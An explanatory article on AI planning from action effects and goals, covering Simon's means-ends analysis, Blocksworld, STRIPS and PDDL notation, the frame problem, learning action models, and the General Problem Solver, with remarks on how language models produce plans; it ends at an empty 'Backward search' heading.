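# Planning from knowledge of action effects and a goal, in classical AI and in language models

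## The idea and the terms it needs

Planning, in artificial intelligence, is the task of working out in advance which actions will achieve a goal. Researchers have written planning programs since the late 1950s, and many of these rest on the idea that a planner needs a memory of how each action changes the world and a description of the goal state. The planner uses these to look for actions whose remembered effects turn the present state into the goal state. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also produce plans. But their developers trained them to continue text and built in neither the memory nor the description, so it takes some work to find out how far this account of planning fits them.

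Ghallab, Nau and Traverso open their textbook *Automated Planning and Acting* with two questions for any agent that deliberates: what will happen if it performs an action, and which actions should it perform to produce a desired effect? A record of action effects answers the first question directly. Most of the difficulty of planning lies in the second, because the agent has to start from the effect and find actions that produce it.

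### Blueprints and recipes

An early statement of the account comes from Simon's (1962) *The Architecture of Complexity*, a paper on the structure of complex systems in nature and society. Simon distinguished two ways of describing the same thing. A *state description* of a circle defines it as the set of all points equidistant from a given point. A *process description* gives the steps for making one, which are to fix one arm of a compass and rotate the other until it returns to where it started. Anyone who follows the process description produces an object that satisfies the state description. Blueprints and most diagrams are state descriptions, while recipes and differential equations are process descriptions.

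Herbert Simon, who was then writing some of the first AI programs with Allen Newell, thought that every adaptive organism uses both kinds of description. It senses the world as states and acts on it through processes, so to survive it has to match goals described as states with actions described as processes. It must find the difference between the existing state and the desired one, and then find the process that will remove that difference. Simon called this means-end analysis (later writers mostly say *means-ends analysis*) and thought human problem solving was basically a form of it, in which the task is "given a blueprint, to find the corresponding recipe".

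Simon used the same distinction to answer the puzzle in Plato's *Meno* of how anyone can recognise the solution to a problem without already knowing it. Plato concluded that all learning is remembering. Simon's answer is that whoever poses a problem already has a state description of the solution and lacks only the process. They can check a candidate process by working out what state it would produce and comparing that with the state they want. Checking a plan is therefore a different task from finding one, and usually much easier.

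Simon returned to the idea in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, a book of lectures first published in 1969, where he emphasized memory. A goal-seeking system stores information about states of the world and about actions, and it can reach its goals only to the extent that it has built up associations between particular changes and the actions that bring them about, reliably or not. These associations lead from a wanted change to an action. A modern *action model* records when each action can be done and which properties it changes, and is usually organized by action. The information is the same, but a planner that starts from its goal has to look it up by effect.

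Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, turned the idea into a specification for a machine. In *Difference-Engines*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), he set three conditions. The machine must contain a description of a desired situation. It must have subagents, or small component processes, that respond to differences between the desired situation and the actual one. Each subagent's actions must tend to reduce the difference that triggered it. Minsky took the design from the General Problem Solver, a program that Newell, Simon and Clifford Shaw wrote in 1957, and offered it as an explanation of what it is to have a goal. In *Common Sense*, a later draft chapter, Minsky (2005) gave the example of a baby's body temperature. An infant that is too hot sweats or stretches out, and one that is too cold curls up and shivers. He counted this inborn arrangement as a difference-engine.

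In the same chapter, an imaginary student asks whether a goal must represent the whole desired situation or whether a list of desired properties would do. Minsky replies that it is a matter of degree, since nobody could specify every aspect of a situation, and that a single property may be enough. Goals in planning programs are likewise nearly always partial descriptions.

A difference-engine needs prediction to become a planner. Minsky pointed out that it cannot plan several steps ahead by itself, so it cannot accept a short-term loss for a larger gain later. The baby shivers and finds out whether it gets warmer, but it never compares two courses of action before taking one. In *A World of Differences*, another section of *The Society of Mind*, Minsky observed that whoever can predict how various procedures will affect a situation avoids the effort and risk of carrying them out. A planner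 uses its memory of effects to make such predictions, trying out sequences of actions on a description of the world without changing the world itself.

A planner also needs a way to try out actions. Nau (2025), in *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, a set of lecture slides for a newer textbook, lists three requirements for deliberation: a representation of the problem, an end to aim at and a solver, with past experience as a possible extra. The two-part account includes the first two but leaves out the solver. This matters little with three blocks on a table, where almost any search method will succeed. It matters a good deal for larger problems, and for language models, which may have the knowledge but no dependable way to search through it.

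### A problem with three blocks

The standard toy example of planning is *Blocksworld*, in which a robot hand moves blocks one at a time to build stacks. Teachers have used one small Blocksworld problem since the 1970s. Block C starts on block A, and blocks A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C.

A *state* describes the world at one moment as the set of *properties* that hold. The initial state here has six: C is on A, A is on the table, B is on the table, B is clear, C is clear, and the hand is empty. A block is "clear" when it has nothing on top of it and is free to take. Any property not listed is false, so A is not clear.

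The hand has four *actions*. It can unstack a block from another block, stack a block it holds onto another, pick a block up from the table, or put one down there. Each action has *preconditions*, the properties that must hold before the hand can do it, and *effects*, the properties that it makes true or false. Bundy and Zimmer's *AI2 Module 4 Tutorial 4*, a set of worked answers from the University of Edinburgh, defines unstacking in full. The hand can unstack x from y if x is on y, x is clear and the hand is empty. Afterwards, y is clear and the hand holds x, and it is no longer true that x is on y, that x is clear or that the hand is empty.

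Their solution to the three-block problem takes six actions. A reader can check it by confirming that each action's preconditions hold in the state the previous action produced.

| Step | Action | What must hold first | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | | C on A; A and B on the table; B and C clear; hand empty |
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C on A; C clear; hand empty | A and B on the table; A and B clear; hand holds C |
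| 2 | Put C down | hand holds C | A, B and C on the table; all three clear; hand empty |
| 3 | Pick up B | B on the table; B clear; hand empty | A and C on the table; A and C clear; hand holds B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | hand holds B; C clear | A and C on the table; B on C; A and B clear; hand empty |
| 5 | Pick up A | A on the table; A clear; hand empty | C on the table; B on C; B clear; hand holds A |
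| 6 | Stack A on B | hand holds A; B clear | C on the table; B on C; A on B; A clear; hand empty |

The sequence is a *valid plan* because each action's preconditions hold when the action is taken, and the last state contains both goal properties. The last state also contains three properties that the goal does not mention. With only three blocks, these follow from the two goal properties, so exactly one state satisfies the goal. With a fourth block, D, four states satisfy it, because D can be on the table, on top of A, underneath C, or in the hand.

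A valid plan need not be the shortest one. *Blocks World*, a teaching page from Cardiff University, first reaches a valid plan of ten actions for this problem, in which the hand puts A on B too early and has to take it off again. Removing the four actions that cancel each other leaves the six in the table. No plan can be shorter, because all three blocks have to move and each move takes one action to lift the block and another to release it.

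A plan can also look sensible and be invalid. Suppose the plan had only the last four actions: pick up B, stack it on C, pick up A, stack it on B. These actions mention both goal properties and build the tower from the bottom up, so a quick reader might well accept them. But from the initial state, the third action fails because C, now with B on top of it, is still on A. To notice this, the reader has to keep track of C being on A, a property that no action in the list refers to.

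### Planning, recall and policy

Someone watching a hand carry out the six actions cannot tell from the movements alone how the machine arrived at them. There are at least three possibilities.

The machine may have planned in the sense just described, using the action model to search for a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal. Or it may have recalled the whole sequence from an earlier occasion. In Minsky's everyday example of recall, a woman called Joan has to travel from Boston to New York for a meeting. She knows a "script" for an airplane trip, so she need not work out that getting to the airport comes before boarding. People also reuse solutions to problems that only resemble the present one, and in *A World of Differences* Minsky called this our most ordinary way of doing things.

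The remaining possibility is a *policy*, a fixed rule that gives an action for each situation. Six entries are enough here: if C is on A and the hand is empty, unstack C; if the hand holds C, put it down; if all three blocks are on the table and the hand is empty, pick up B; if the hand holds B, stack it on C; if B is on C with A on the table and the hand empty, pick up A; if the hand holds A, stack it on B. The policy contains no description of the goal and no record of what any action does, yet it produces the same behaviour.

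The three behave differently when the problem changes. Suppose B rather than C sits on A at the start, with C on the table and the goal as before. A planner finds a new plan of four actions: unstack B from A, stack B on C, pick up A, and stack A on B. The recalled plan fails at its first action, because C is not on A. The policy has no entry for the opening situation and does nothing, unless whoever wrote it thought of this case. Or suppose an engineer gives the hand a new action that moves a block from one place to another in a single step. Once the action model includes it, a planner can solve the original problem in three actions, while the recalled plan and the policy still take six.

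Hector Geffner, a planning researcher, described the contrast in terms of functions in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (2018). Both learners and solvers map inputs to outputs. A learner derives the whole function from data or experience, whereas a solver computes the output for each input from a model. He compared learners to the fast, opaque and inflexible intuitive mind that psychologists call System 1, and solvers to the slow, transparent and general System 2. Planners are one kind of solver in his scheme. Their slowness is a drawback because they have to search afresh for each new problem, while a policy gives an output immediately.

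Engineers often want both a model-based solver and a model-free controller. *From model-based learning to model-free behaviour with Meta-Interpretive Learning* (2025) treats their strengths as complementary and aims to combine their abilities in a robot that surveys places with changing and unobserved features. The boundary between the two is also less sharp than the definitions suggest. An engineer can run a planner on many problems and store the answers as a policy, and an agent that recalls an old plan may use knowledge of action effects to repair it. A system's behaviour on familiar problems is therefore poor evidence of how it works.

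### How a language model writes a plan

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model takes in all the text so far, starting with the *prompt* (whatever the user and the developer have supplied), and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the step. The computation depends on the model's *weights*, a very large set of numbers that are adjusted during training and normally stay fixed while the model is in use.

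A model asked directly for the three-block plan has to choose between "unstack C" and "pick up B" before it has written anything else. It may instead start with *reasoning tokens*, intermediate text before the final answer, in which it can list the properties that hold after each action, follow a sequence until it fails and try another. In both cases the network receives its own earlier output as input for the next token. The basic procedure has no dedicated component for an action model and no check that the finished plan is valid. If the network does either job, it learned to in training, and the plan alone does not show whether the network worked it out from action effects, recalled it or used something like a policy. A correct answer to the three-block problem is especially weak evidence of planning from action effects, because the solution has been on public course pages, such as those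 from Edinburgh and Cardiff, for years, and a model may well have seen it in training.

A language model can get knowledge of what actions do from its training or from its prompt. Training on a lot of text about stacking and lifting things can leave a model able to continue "after you take C off A, block A is" with "clear", though nobody wrote that rule into the model and nobody can read it off the weights. In the prompt, a user can write out an explicit action model, such as four actions with the preconditions and effects of each, in English or in a formal notation like PDDL, the standard language for planning problems.

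The difference matters when a model produces a bad plan. If the prompt contained no action model, the model may have lacked the facts, or it may have had them and failed to use them. If the prompt contained a complete action model, missing facts can't explain the failure, and the fault is more likely in tracking the state or in the search. The model still needs its weights to interpret the written rules, and what it learned in training can conflict with a rule that describes an unusual world. Reasoning tokens make the distinction even less clear, because a model can use its weights to write out preconditions that the prompt omitted. Those preconditions then become part of the text it works from, whether or not they are correct.

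## Recording what each action changes

An action model needs a notation, whether a user writes it into a prompt or an engineer writes it for a planning program. The usual notation comes from STRIPS (the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver), which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed around 1970 to plan for Shakey, a robot that pushed boxes from room to room. In *STRIPS, a retrospective* (1993), Fikes and Nilsson wrote that the program could solve only fairly simple problems and that its key contribution was arguably its way of describing actions. Most planning research built on that framework for many years.

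### A planning problem as four sets

In the simplified form that planning researchers now use, a STRIPS problem has four parts:

- P, the set of all properties that might hold in the world
- A, the set of actions
- s0, the initial state, which is the subset of P that holds at the start
- G, the goal, which is the subset of P that has to hold at the end

For each action a, the action model stores three subsets of P: the preconditions, pre(a), and the effects, split into an add list, add(a), of properties that become true and a delete list, del(a), of properties that become false. An agent can do a in state s only if every member of pre(a) is in s. The next state, s′, is then

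s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

An action changes the current state by first removing everything on its delete list and then adding everything on its add list. A program that checks a plan applies this rule once for each action.

The deletions come first because the same fact can appear on both lists. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) gives the example of push(k, m, n), in which the robot pushes object k from place m to place n. The action deletes the facts that the robot and the object are at m, and adds the facts that they are at n. If m and n are the same place, deleting first keeps both locations on record, whereas adding first would erase them.

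The original program represented a state as a set of logical formulas, which could include general rules, such as "an object in one place is not in a different place", as well as individual facts. It used a theorem prover to check whether an action's preconditions followed from these formulas. The simplified form doesn't need a theorem prover, because it only checks whether each precondition is in the set of facts.

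### Blocksworld in this notation

Blocksworld needs five kinds of property: on(x, y), on-table(x), clear(x), holding(x) and hand-empty. *ActionReasoningBench* (2024), a test of reasoning about actions, includes a full listing of the four actions, which comes to this:

| Action | Preconditions | Add list | Delete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick-up(x) | on-table(x), clear(x), hand-empty | holding(x) | on-table(x), clear(x), hand-empty |
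| put-down(x) | holding(x) | on-table(x), clear(x), hand-empty | holding(x) |
| stack(x, y) | holding(x), clear(y) | on(x, y), clear(x), hand-empty | holding(x), clear(y) |
| unstack(x, y) | on(x, y), clear(x), hand-empty | holding(x), clear(y) | on(x, y), clear(x), hand-empty |

In each row the preconditions and the delete list are identical, so every action makes its own preconditions false. This is a quirk of Blocksworld. Loading a truck at a depot, by contrast, requires the truck to be at the depot and leaves it there.

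The initial state of the three-block problem, with C on A, is

s0 = {on(C, A), on-table(A), on-table(B), clear(B), clear(C), hand-empty}

The first action of the six-step plan is unstack(C, A). Its preconditions are on(C, A), clear(C) and hand-empty, and all three are in s0. Crossing them out leaves on-table(A), on-table(B) and clear(B). Writing in the add list gives

s1 = {on-table(A), on-table(B), clear(A), clear(B), holding(C)}

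The second action is put-down(C), which needs only holding(C). The rule removes that property and adds three others:

s2 = {on-table(A), on-table(B), on-table(C), clear(A), clear(B), clear(C), hand-empty}

The rows of the table are *lifted* actions, which have variables in place of block names. Filling in the names gives *grounded* actions, such as unstack(C, A). With three blocks, the four lifted actions yield 18 grounded ones, and P contains 16 properties. P has 65,536 subsets, but only 22 of them are states that the blocks and the hand can be in. The rest describe impossible worlds, such as one where A is on B and B is on A. The notation does not exclude these worlds. The only reason the hand never reaches one is that whoever wrote the four actions chose the lists carefully.

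PDDL stores the same information as text that a planner can read. Drew McDermott and colleagues devised it in 1998 for an international planning competition, so that different planners could attempt the same problems. Here is unstack in PDDL, where question marks indicate variables and "not" marks a deletion:

```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (hand-empty))
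  :effect (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y)
               (not (on ?x ?y)) (not (clear ?x)) (not (hand-empty))))
```

A PDDL user writes a domain description, which contains the kinds of property and the actions, and a problem description, which contains the objects, the initial state and the goal. This division matches the two-part account of planning, since the domain records what actions do and can be reused for any number of goals.

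### The frame problem

None of the four action descriptions lists what the action leaves unchanged. Unstacking C from A does not move B, and a person reading the list assumes this. A program that reasons by strict logic can't assume it, because "B is on the table now" does not follow from "B was on the table before and the hand then unstacked C".

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into this difficulty, now known as the *frame problem*, in 1969. They were trying to prove formally that one person could get into conversation with another by looking up a number in the telephone book and dialling it. The proof failed because their premises stated what looking up a number achieves, but did not guarantee that the caller still had a telephone afterwards or that the other person was still at home. They could repair the proof by adding these facts as assumptions, but they saw that n actions and m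 properties might require as many as m × n such statements.

The three-block problem has 18 actions and 16 properties, which makes 288 pairs of an action and a property. The add and delete lists account for 84 of these pairs, and in the other 204 the action leaves the property unchanged. With ten blocks, the lists account for 980 pairs and leave 23,220. One general formula can cover many of the unchanged pairs, but the program still has to apply it each time it matters. In *STRIPS*, an early technical note on the program of that name, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) described this repeated work in a planner by their colleague Cordell Green that relied entirely on theorem proving. Whenever that planner evaluated a robot move, it might have to prove again that a box the robot had not touched was still in its place.

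Their remedy was to name only the properties that an action changes and assume that all others stay the same. They calculated the next state with a separate procedure outside the logic and used the theorem prover only for questions within a single state. In the update rule, the term s − del(a) expresses the assumption by keeping everything in the current state that is not on the delete list. McCarthy and Hayes had themselves suggested describing actions in a similar way, with unmentioned properties presumed unchanged.

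In their retrospective, Fikes and Nilsson called this the "STRIPS assumption". They described their solution to the frame problem as "vague and flawed" and noted that many years passed before anyone gave it a precise meaning. It worked well enough for planning, but it requires that the lists be complete, that only one action happen at a time, that each action be effectively instantaneous, and that nothing change except through the planned actions.

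### Where fixed lists fall short

Fikes and Nilsson encountered the problem of *indirect effects* immediately. Suppose the program has worked out from the positions of two boxes that they are next to each other, and has stored that fact. If the robot pushes one box away, the stored fact becomes false, but the push action's delete list contains only positions. To handle this, they divided properties into primitive ones, which actions change, and derived ones. The program recorded which primitive facts supported each derived fact, and stopped relying on the derived fact once any of those no longer held.

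Blocksworld has indirect effects too. Whether a block is clear depends on whether anything is on top of it, but the four actions treat "clear" as a primitive property and list changes to it explicitly. This works because each action affects the clearness of at most two blocks. It doesn't work for a property such as above(x, y), which is true if x is anywhere higher than y in the same stack. Lifting the top block off a stack of five makes four "above" facts false, and lifting it off a stack of nine makes eight false, so a fixed delete list cannot cover every case. *Task Planning in Robotics* (2018), a comparison of two planning notations, used an extended Blocksworld with this property, defined by a rule that refers to itself: x is above y if x is on y, or if x is on some block that is above y. PDDL has allowed such rules since version 2.2, in 2004. The planner recomputes the derived properties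 after each action, so the actions need not mention them.

An action's effects may also depend on the circumstances. If block A is wide enough to hold two small blocks side by side, stacking B on A leaves A clear if A was empty, but not if C was already there. A STRIPS action cannot describe this because its add and delete lists are the same wherever the agent uses it. Edwin Pednault's Action Description Language (ADL), from 1987, adds *conditional effects*, which apply only when a stated condition holds, such as deleting clear(A) when C is on A. An engineer using ADL can also state an effect for every object of some kind, for example that driving a truck changes the location of every package inside it. PDDL inherited both features.

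Conditional effects make a description shorter but don't make new problems solvable in principle. A program can translate them back into STRIPS by splitting the action into one version for when the condition holds and another for when it doesn't. Two independent conditions need four versions and ten need 1,024, so the translation can become very large. Even so, many leading planners accept ADL and convert it into something close to STRIPS before searching.

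*Numerical quantities* are also awkward to record in STRIPS, because each property is either true or false. To record fuel, an engineer would need separate properties for one litre, two litres and so on, and a version of the drive action for each level. In 2002, PDDL 2.1 added numbers that actions can increase or decrease, and actions that take time. A further extension, PDDL+, covers quantities that keep changing on their own once an action has started the process, like the water level in a filling tank.

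When an action's outcome is uncertain, a planner cannot calculate a single next state. If a robot hand drops a block one time in ten, for example, a model can only give a probability for each possible next state. ADL and the main versions of PDDL cannot express these probabilities, but two related languages can. PPDDL adds probabilities to PDDL's effects, and RDDL also handles cases where the agent cannot observe the whole state.

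Shakey's actions often went wrong, and its designers dealt with this outside the action model. Before each step, a monitoring program checked whether the rest of the plan could still work. It looked only at the properties that the remaining actions and the goal relied on, since most differences from the predicted state don't matter. In the three-block plan, after the hand has put C down, the last four actions rely on all seven properties in s2 except on-table(C), so the plan would still succeed if the hand had accidentally set C down on a fourth block.

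### Learning the lists from observation

*Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) describes writing an action model by hand as notoriously hard. Some researchers now have language models draft the PDDL. A program can also learn the model from records of an agent acting.

Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, considered cases where the agent cannot afford to learn from mistakes. Their example was a team of tiny robots that deliver drugs inside a patient's body. The learning program never experiments. It receives records of plans that someone else has already carried out successfully, each giving the full state before and after every action. For each action it then does the following:

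1. Assume that the action requires everything, meaning every property and the negation of every property, and that it has no effects.
2. For each recorded use of the action, strike from the preconditions anything that did not hold beforehand. The action succeeded without it, so it cannot be a requirement.
3. Add to the effects anything that held afterwards but not beforehand. Only the action could have brought it about.
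4. When the records run out, give the resulting model to an ordinary planner.

In the three-block world, P has 16 members, so the program starts with 32 supposed preconditions for the action "pick up B". These contradict each other, so the planner can't use an action that has never been observed. Suppose the records show the hand picking up B three times.

| Situation before the hand picks up B | Preconditions struck out | Number left |
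|---|---|---|
| All three blocks on the table | the 16 that did not hold | 16 |
| C on A | on-table(C), clear(A), not on(C, A) | 13 |
| A on C | on-table(A), clear(C), not on(A, C) | 10 |

The first record shows all the effects: the hand now holds B, B is no longer on the table or clear, and the hand is no longer empty. Finding the preconditions takes more records. After one record, the program still requires A and C to be on the table. After three, the only positive conditions left are on-table(B), clear(B) and hand-empty, which are the correct ones. The other seven conditions are negations, such as "the hand is not holding A". They are harmless because all of them are true in any possible state where the three real preconditions hold.

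The program never strikes out a real precondition, because a real precondition held every time the action succeeded, though its list may include unnecessary ones. It could still miss an effect. If the records show a robot closing a door only when the door was already closed, nothing changes and the program records no effect. But "the door is closed" also stays on the list of preconditions, so the planner will use the action only when the door is already closed and the missed effect makes no difference. Every plan it finds with the learned model will therefore work in the real world, as long as the real world fits the STRIPS description.

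Other learning methods aim only for a model consistent with the records, which is a weaker standard. Juba and colleagues point out that a model with all the right effects but no preconditions agrees with every record of a successful action, yet a planner using it could propose picking up a block that has another on top of it.

Ensuring safety means the planner may miss plans that exist, and with no records it can do nothing. How many records it needs depends on how it generalizes. The 2017 version learned each grounded action separately, so a record of the hand picking up B didn't help it learn about picking up C, and a model learned with eight blocks was useless with nine. The 2021 version learns lifted actions and pools all the records of pick-up(x). It considers only conditions on x alone or on no block, such as the hand being empty, so it ignores the positions of the other blocks. One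 record is then enough to reduce the preconditions of pick-up to the correct three and some harmless negations.

Juba and colleagues also proved how many recorded plans are enough in the worst case. Suppose that the recorded problems and the future ones come from the same source, that the learned model should fail on at most a fraction ε of the solvable problems, and that the chance of ending up with a worse model should be at most δ. Then it suffices to have

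m ≥ (1/ε) × (2 ln 3 × K + ln(1/δ))

recorded plans, where K counts the ways of filling the slots in each kind of property with the variables of each action. For a small delivery domain with a truck and packages, setting both ε and δ to 5% gives 324 plans. For the four Blocksworld actions K is 32, and the formula gives 1,467, however many blocks there are. Real cases need far fewer. In tests on twelve domains from the planning competition, the program recovered the true model from one recorded plan in eleven of them and from two in the other. In Blocksworld it needed 13 before-and-after observations with seven blocks and 42 with fourteen. FAMA, a rival method that aims only for consistency, needed 22 and 72.

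Those tests were favourable to the method, since the records came from a planner running on the true model and contained no errors. The method as stated requires a complete description of the state at every step, in terms of the right properties, and assumes that actions have definite outcomes. Juba and colleagues think these conditions are reasonable for video games and for warehouses with reliable sensors. They expect the method could handle some kinds of random error in the records, though safety would then be highly probable rather than guaranteed. The lifted version also assumes that each variable of an action stands for a different object. If an action takes two objects but appears in the records only with the same object in both places, the program can't determine which of the two an effect belongs to. A more elaborate version of the algorithm handles this by restricting the action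 to cases where this ambiguity makes no difference.

A learner can also be optimistic and assume as few preconditions as the records allow. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) treats the cautious and the optimistic model as two ends of the range that the evidence permits. Plans from the optimistic model may fail, but the model has a plan for every task that can be solved in the real world, so a task for which it has no plan is impossible. Failed attempts narrow the range from the optimistic end. If the hand tries and fails to pick up A while C is on top of it, pick-up must have a precondition that was not met.

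Other researchers have built learners that don't need to observe complete states. In one experiment in *Learning Partially Observable Deterministic Action Models* (2014), the learner observed 1,000 random actions in a Blocksworld with 209 properties, but it observed only ten properties at each step. It produced a formula describing the action models consistent with those observations, and the experimenters could extract an example model from the formula.

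The effects of actions can even be learned from action sequences alone. For example, if the hand never picks up two blocks without releasing one in between, then picking up must remove a condition that releasing restores. *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (2025) sets the task of telling valid action sequences from invalid ones without seeing any states. It shows that this is equivalent to predicting which actions can come next, the same kind of prediction that a language model makes about words.

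Action sequences recorded in the real world may still lack details that STRIPS expects. An observer would naturally write "the hand unstacked C", but the STRIPS action is unstack(C, A). Naming A is redundant because C can only be on one block. *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (2025) introduced a variant called STRIPS+, in which records can omit such names and the learner finds a description that identifies the missing object, such as "the block that C is on". Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2026), in *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information*, extended this to records that are incomplete about both actions and states, and worked out when a program can still recover a model equivalent to the original.

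## Working from the goal to the action

A planner that starts from its goal has to look up actions by their effects. With 18 grounded actions, as in the three-block problem, it can check the whole list. A planner with thousands of actions needs a faster way to find the few that produce a wanted change.

### The General Problem Solver

The General Problem Solver (GPS) used a lookup table to work from the goal to the action. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote it after the Logic Theorist, which produced the first mechanical proof of a theorem on 9 August 1956, according to *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992). Everything in the Logic Theorist was specific to propositional logic, and the three now wanted one program that could model human behaviour in many domains. They asked college students to solve logic problems while thinking aloud, and designed GPS to match what the students said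 and wrote as closely as possible.

They presented the program in Paris in June 1959, and the magazine Computers and Automation (1959) printed their paper a month later. GPS works on *objects* and *operators*. An operator turns one object into another, as a saw turns logs into boards. In chess, the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves. In logic, they are formulas and rules of inference, and in a planning problem, they are states and actions.

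The paper illustrates means-ends analysis with a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The obstacle is distance, which a car can change, but the car won't start without a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but nobody there knows that the parent needs one, so the parent has to tell them, which a telephone makes possible. The reasoning starts with the goal of getting to the school and ends with the telephone call, which is the first action the parent will take.

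GPS carries out this kind of reasoning with three types of goal:

- *Transform* object a into object b. GPS compares the two objects and creates a reduce goal for the most important difference. If that succeeds, it yields a new object c, and GPS creates another transform goal, to get from c to b.
- *Reduce* the difference d between a and b. GPS looks up an operator that is relevant to d and creates a goal of applying it to a.
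- *Apply* operator q to object a. If a has the form that q requires, GPS produces the result. Otherwise it creates a goal of transforming a into the required form.

The procedure is recursive because working on any of these goals can create further goals of all three types. In the diagram in Rapaport (2001), *GPS Algorithm*, applying an operator begins with reducing the difference between the current object and the operator's preconditions, so the procedure treats an unmet precondition like an unmet goal. The flat battery is an unmet precondition of driving, so the parent looks for something that supplies batteries.

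Means-ends analysis also needs a fairly informative description of the goal. VanLehn's (1988) review of research on human problem solving, *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition*, lists the minimum that a person has to get from the instructions for a simple puzzle: the initial state, some operators, and an efficient test for whether a state is a solution. A test that gives only a yes or no would not be enough for GPS, which has to compare the present object with the goal part by part to find a difference to work on.

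### The table of connections

Newell, Shaw and Simon called their lookup table the *table of connections*. For each kind of difference, it lists the operators relevant to reducing it. For logic problems, they gave GPS twelve rules and six kinds of difference, and ranked the differences by difficulty. Any difference between parts of two formulas ranks as easier than a difference between the whole formulas. GPS tries to remove the difficult differences first, even if this introduces easier ones.

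The shortened table below lists the hardest differences first, with only one or two of the relevant rules in each row.

| Difference from the wanted formula | Rules that change it |
|---|---|
| A variable is missing | R9: "A" becomes "A or X", where X is any expression |
| There is a variable too many | R8: "A and B" becomes "A" |
| A variable occurs too often or not often enough | R3: "A or A" becomes "A", or the reverse |
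| One formula is negated and the other is not | R5: "A or B" becomes "not (not-A and not-B)", or the reverse |
| The connective is different | R5, and R6: "A implies B" becomes "not-A or B", or the reverse |
| The grouping is different | R4: "A or (B or C)" becomes "(A or B) or C", or the reverse |
| The order of the parts is different | R1: "A and B" becomes "B and A", and the same for "or" |

The programmers supplied this table but pointed out that a program could easily work it out from the rules. The two sides of R1 have A and B in opposite orders, so R1 must be relevant to differences in order. The shortened table comes from the same kind of comparison.

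One problem in Computers and Automation is to transform "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". GPS creates sixteen goals to solve it.

1. Goal 1 is to transform the given formula into the wanted one. GPS finds that their parts are in a different order, since R is on the left in one and on the right in the other. Goal 2 is to reduce this difference. The table gives R1, so Goal 3 is to apply R1, and Goal 4 is to match the formula to the form "A and B" that R1 requires. It matches, with R as A and "not-P implies Q" as B. The result is "(not-P implies Q) and R".
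2. Goal 5 is to transform this new formula into the wanted one. The left part now has "implies" where the wanted formula has "or", and Goal 6 is to reduce that difference. The first rule in the table is R5, so Goal 7 is to apply R5 to the left part. R5 needs a formula with "or" in it, which Goal 8 discovers is missing. Goal 9 would be to change "implies" into "or". GPS rejects Goal 9, because the difference is no easier than the one in Goal 6.
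3. GPS goes back to the table and finds R6. Goals 10 and 11 apply it, with "not-P" as A and Q as B. This gives "not-not-P or Q", and the two negations cancel. The formula is now "(P or Q) and R".
4. Goal 12 finds one remaining difference, the order of P and Q. Goals 13 to 15 remove it with R1, and Goal 16 confirms that the result is identical to the wanted formula.

The table contributed most here, by narrowing twelve rules to one or two candidates each time. Without the ranking, GPS could have kept trying at Goal 9 to change "implies" into "or" as preparation for that same change.

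*A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) describes step by step how a later version solved the same problem with ten goals. This version matched a formula to a rule's required form without creating a separate goal for the matching. It also checked in advance that the rule and the formula had the same main connective, and this check excludes R5 in the second stage.

The guide also shows how much of the program was general. The core, which referred only to objects, operators and differences in the abstract, took up about 4,700 words of computer memory. Information about logic took another 2,100 words, and information about a river-crossing puzzle with missionaries and cannibals took 900. A programmer had to write a separate table of connections and ranking of differences for each task. Newell described what someone would need to supply for trigonometry, which he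 thought an easy case because it is so similar to logic. Even so, the programmer would need to know GPS intimately. A task like chess would raise much harder questions about how to represent the problem at all.

So a person had to judge which operators were relevant to which differences before GPS could use that knowledge. The 1959 paper also contains an alternative. Its trigonometry example does without a simple table and finds relevant operators by comparing the current expression with what each operator would produce. The example proves that (tan + cot) × sin × cos = 1 using 33 goals, but according to Newell's guide, it was simulated by hand and had not yet been run on the computer.

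### Reading relevance from effects

Fikes and Nilsson kept the main cycle of GPS when they wrote STRIPS in 1971. Their program found a difference between the current state and the goal, chose an operator relevant to it, and made that operator's preconditions the next subgoal. To find the difference, STRIPS tried to prove the goal from the facts in the current state. If the proof failed, the unfinished proof served as the difference. An operator was relevant if its add list contained facts that would let the proof continue. STRIPS used this test in place of GPS's table of connections.

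In the simplified notation, the difference is the set of goal properties that do not hold in the current state, G − s. The relevant actions are those that add at least one of them. A program can therefore derive a table of connections from the add lists alone. For Blocksworld it looks like this:

| Missing property | Actions that add it |
|---|---|
| on(x, y) | stack(x, y) |
| on-table(x) | put-down(x) |
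| holding(x) | pick-up(x), unstack(x, y) |
| clear(x) | put-down(x), stack(x, y), unstack(y, x) |
| hand-empty | put-down(x), stack(x, y) |

The planner can now use the same information to predict an action's result and to find the action. If an engineer adds a new action to the model, the planner can retrieve it immediately, without a second table being updated. However, the add lists don't rank the actions, whereas in GPS, whoever wrote the table could put the most promising operators first. For example, the planner can find three actions that make a block clear, but the add lists don't indicate which is sensible when another block is on top of it.

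If the goal is on(A, B) and the initial state is the usual one, with C on A, the planner finds that stack(A, B) adds on(A, B). This action requires holding(A) and clear(B), and only holding(A) is missing. Since A is on the table, the planner chooses pick-up(A), whose only unmet precondition is clear(A). To clear A, it can use unstack(C, A), whose preconditions all hold already. Like the parent who began with the school, the planner has worked back from the goal to an action it can take now.

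STRIPS would then apply unstack(C, A) to its description of the world and continue from the new state. It still can't apply the next action, pick-up(A), because the hand is holding C. Hand-empty was true when the planner first considered pick-up(A), but unstack(C, A), which it chose to satisfy another precondition, made hand-empty false. The planner can fix this with put-down(C) and then finish with pick-up(A) and stack(A, B). This repair takes only one extra action, but a planner can undo a goal in the same way, and that can take much more work to repair.

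### Backward search

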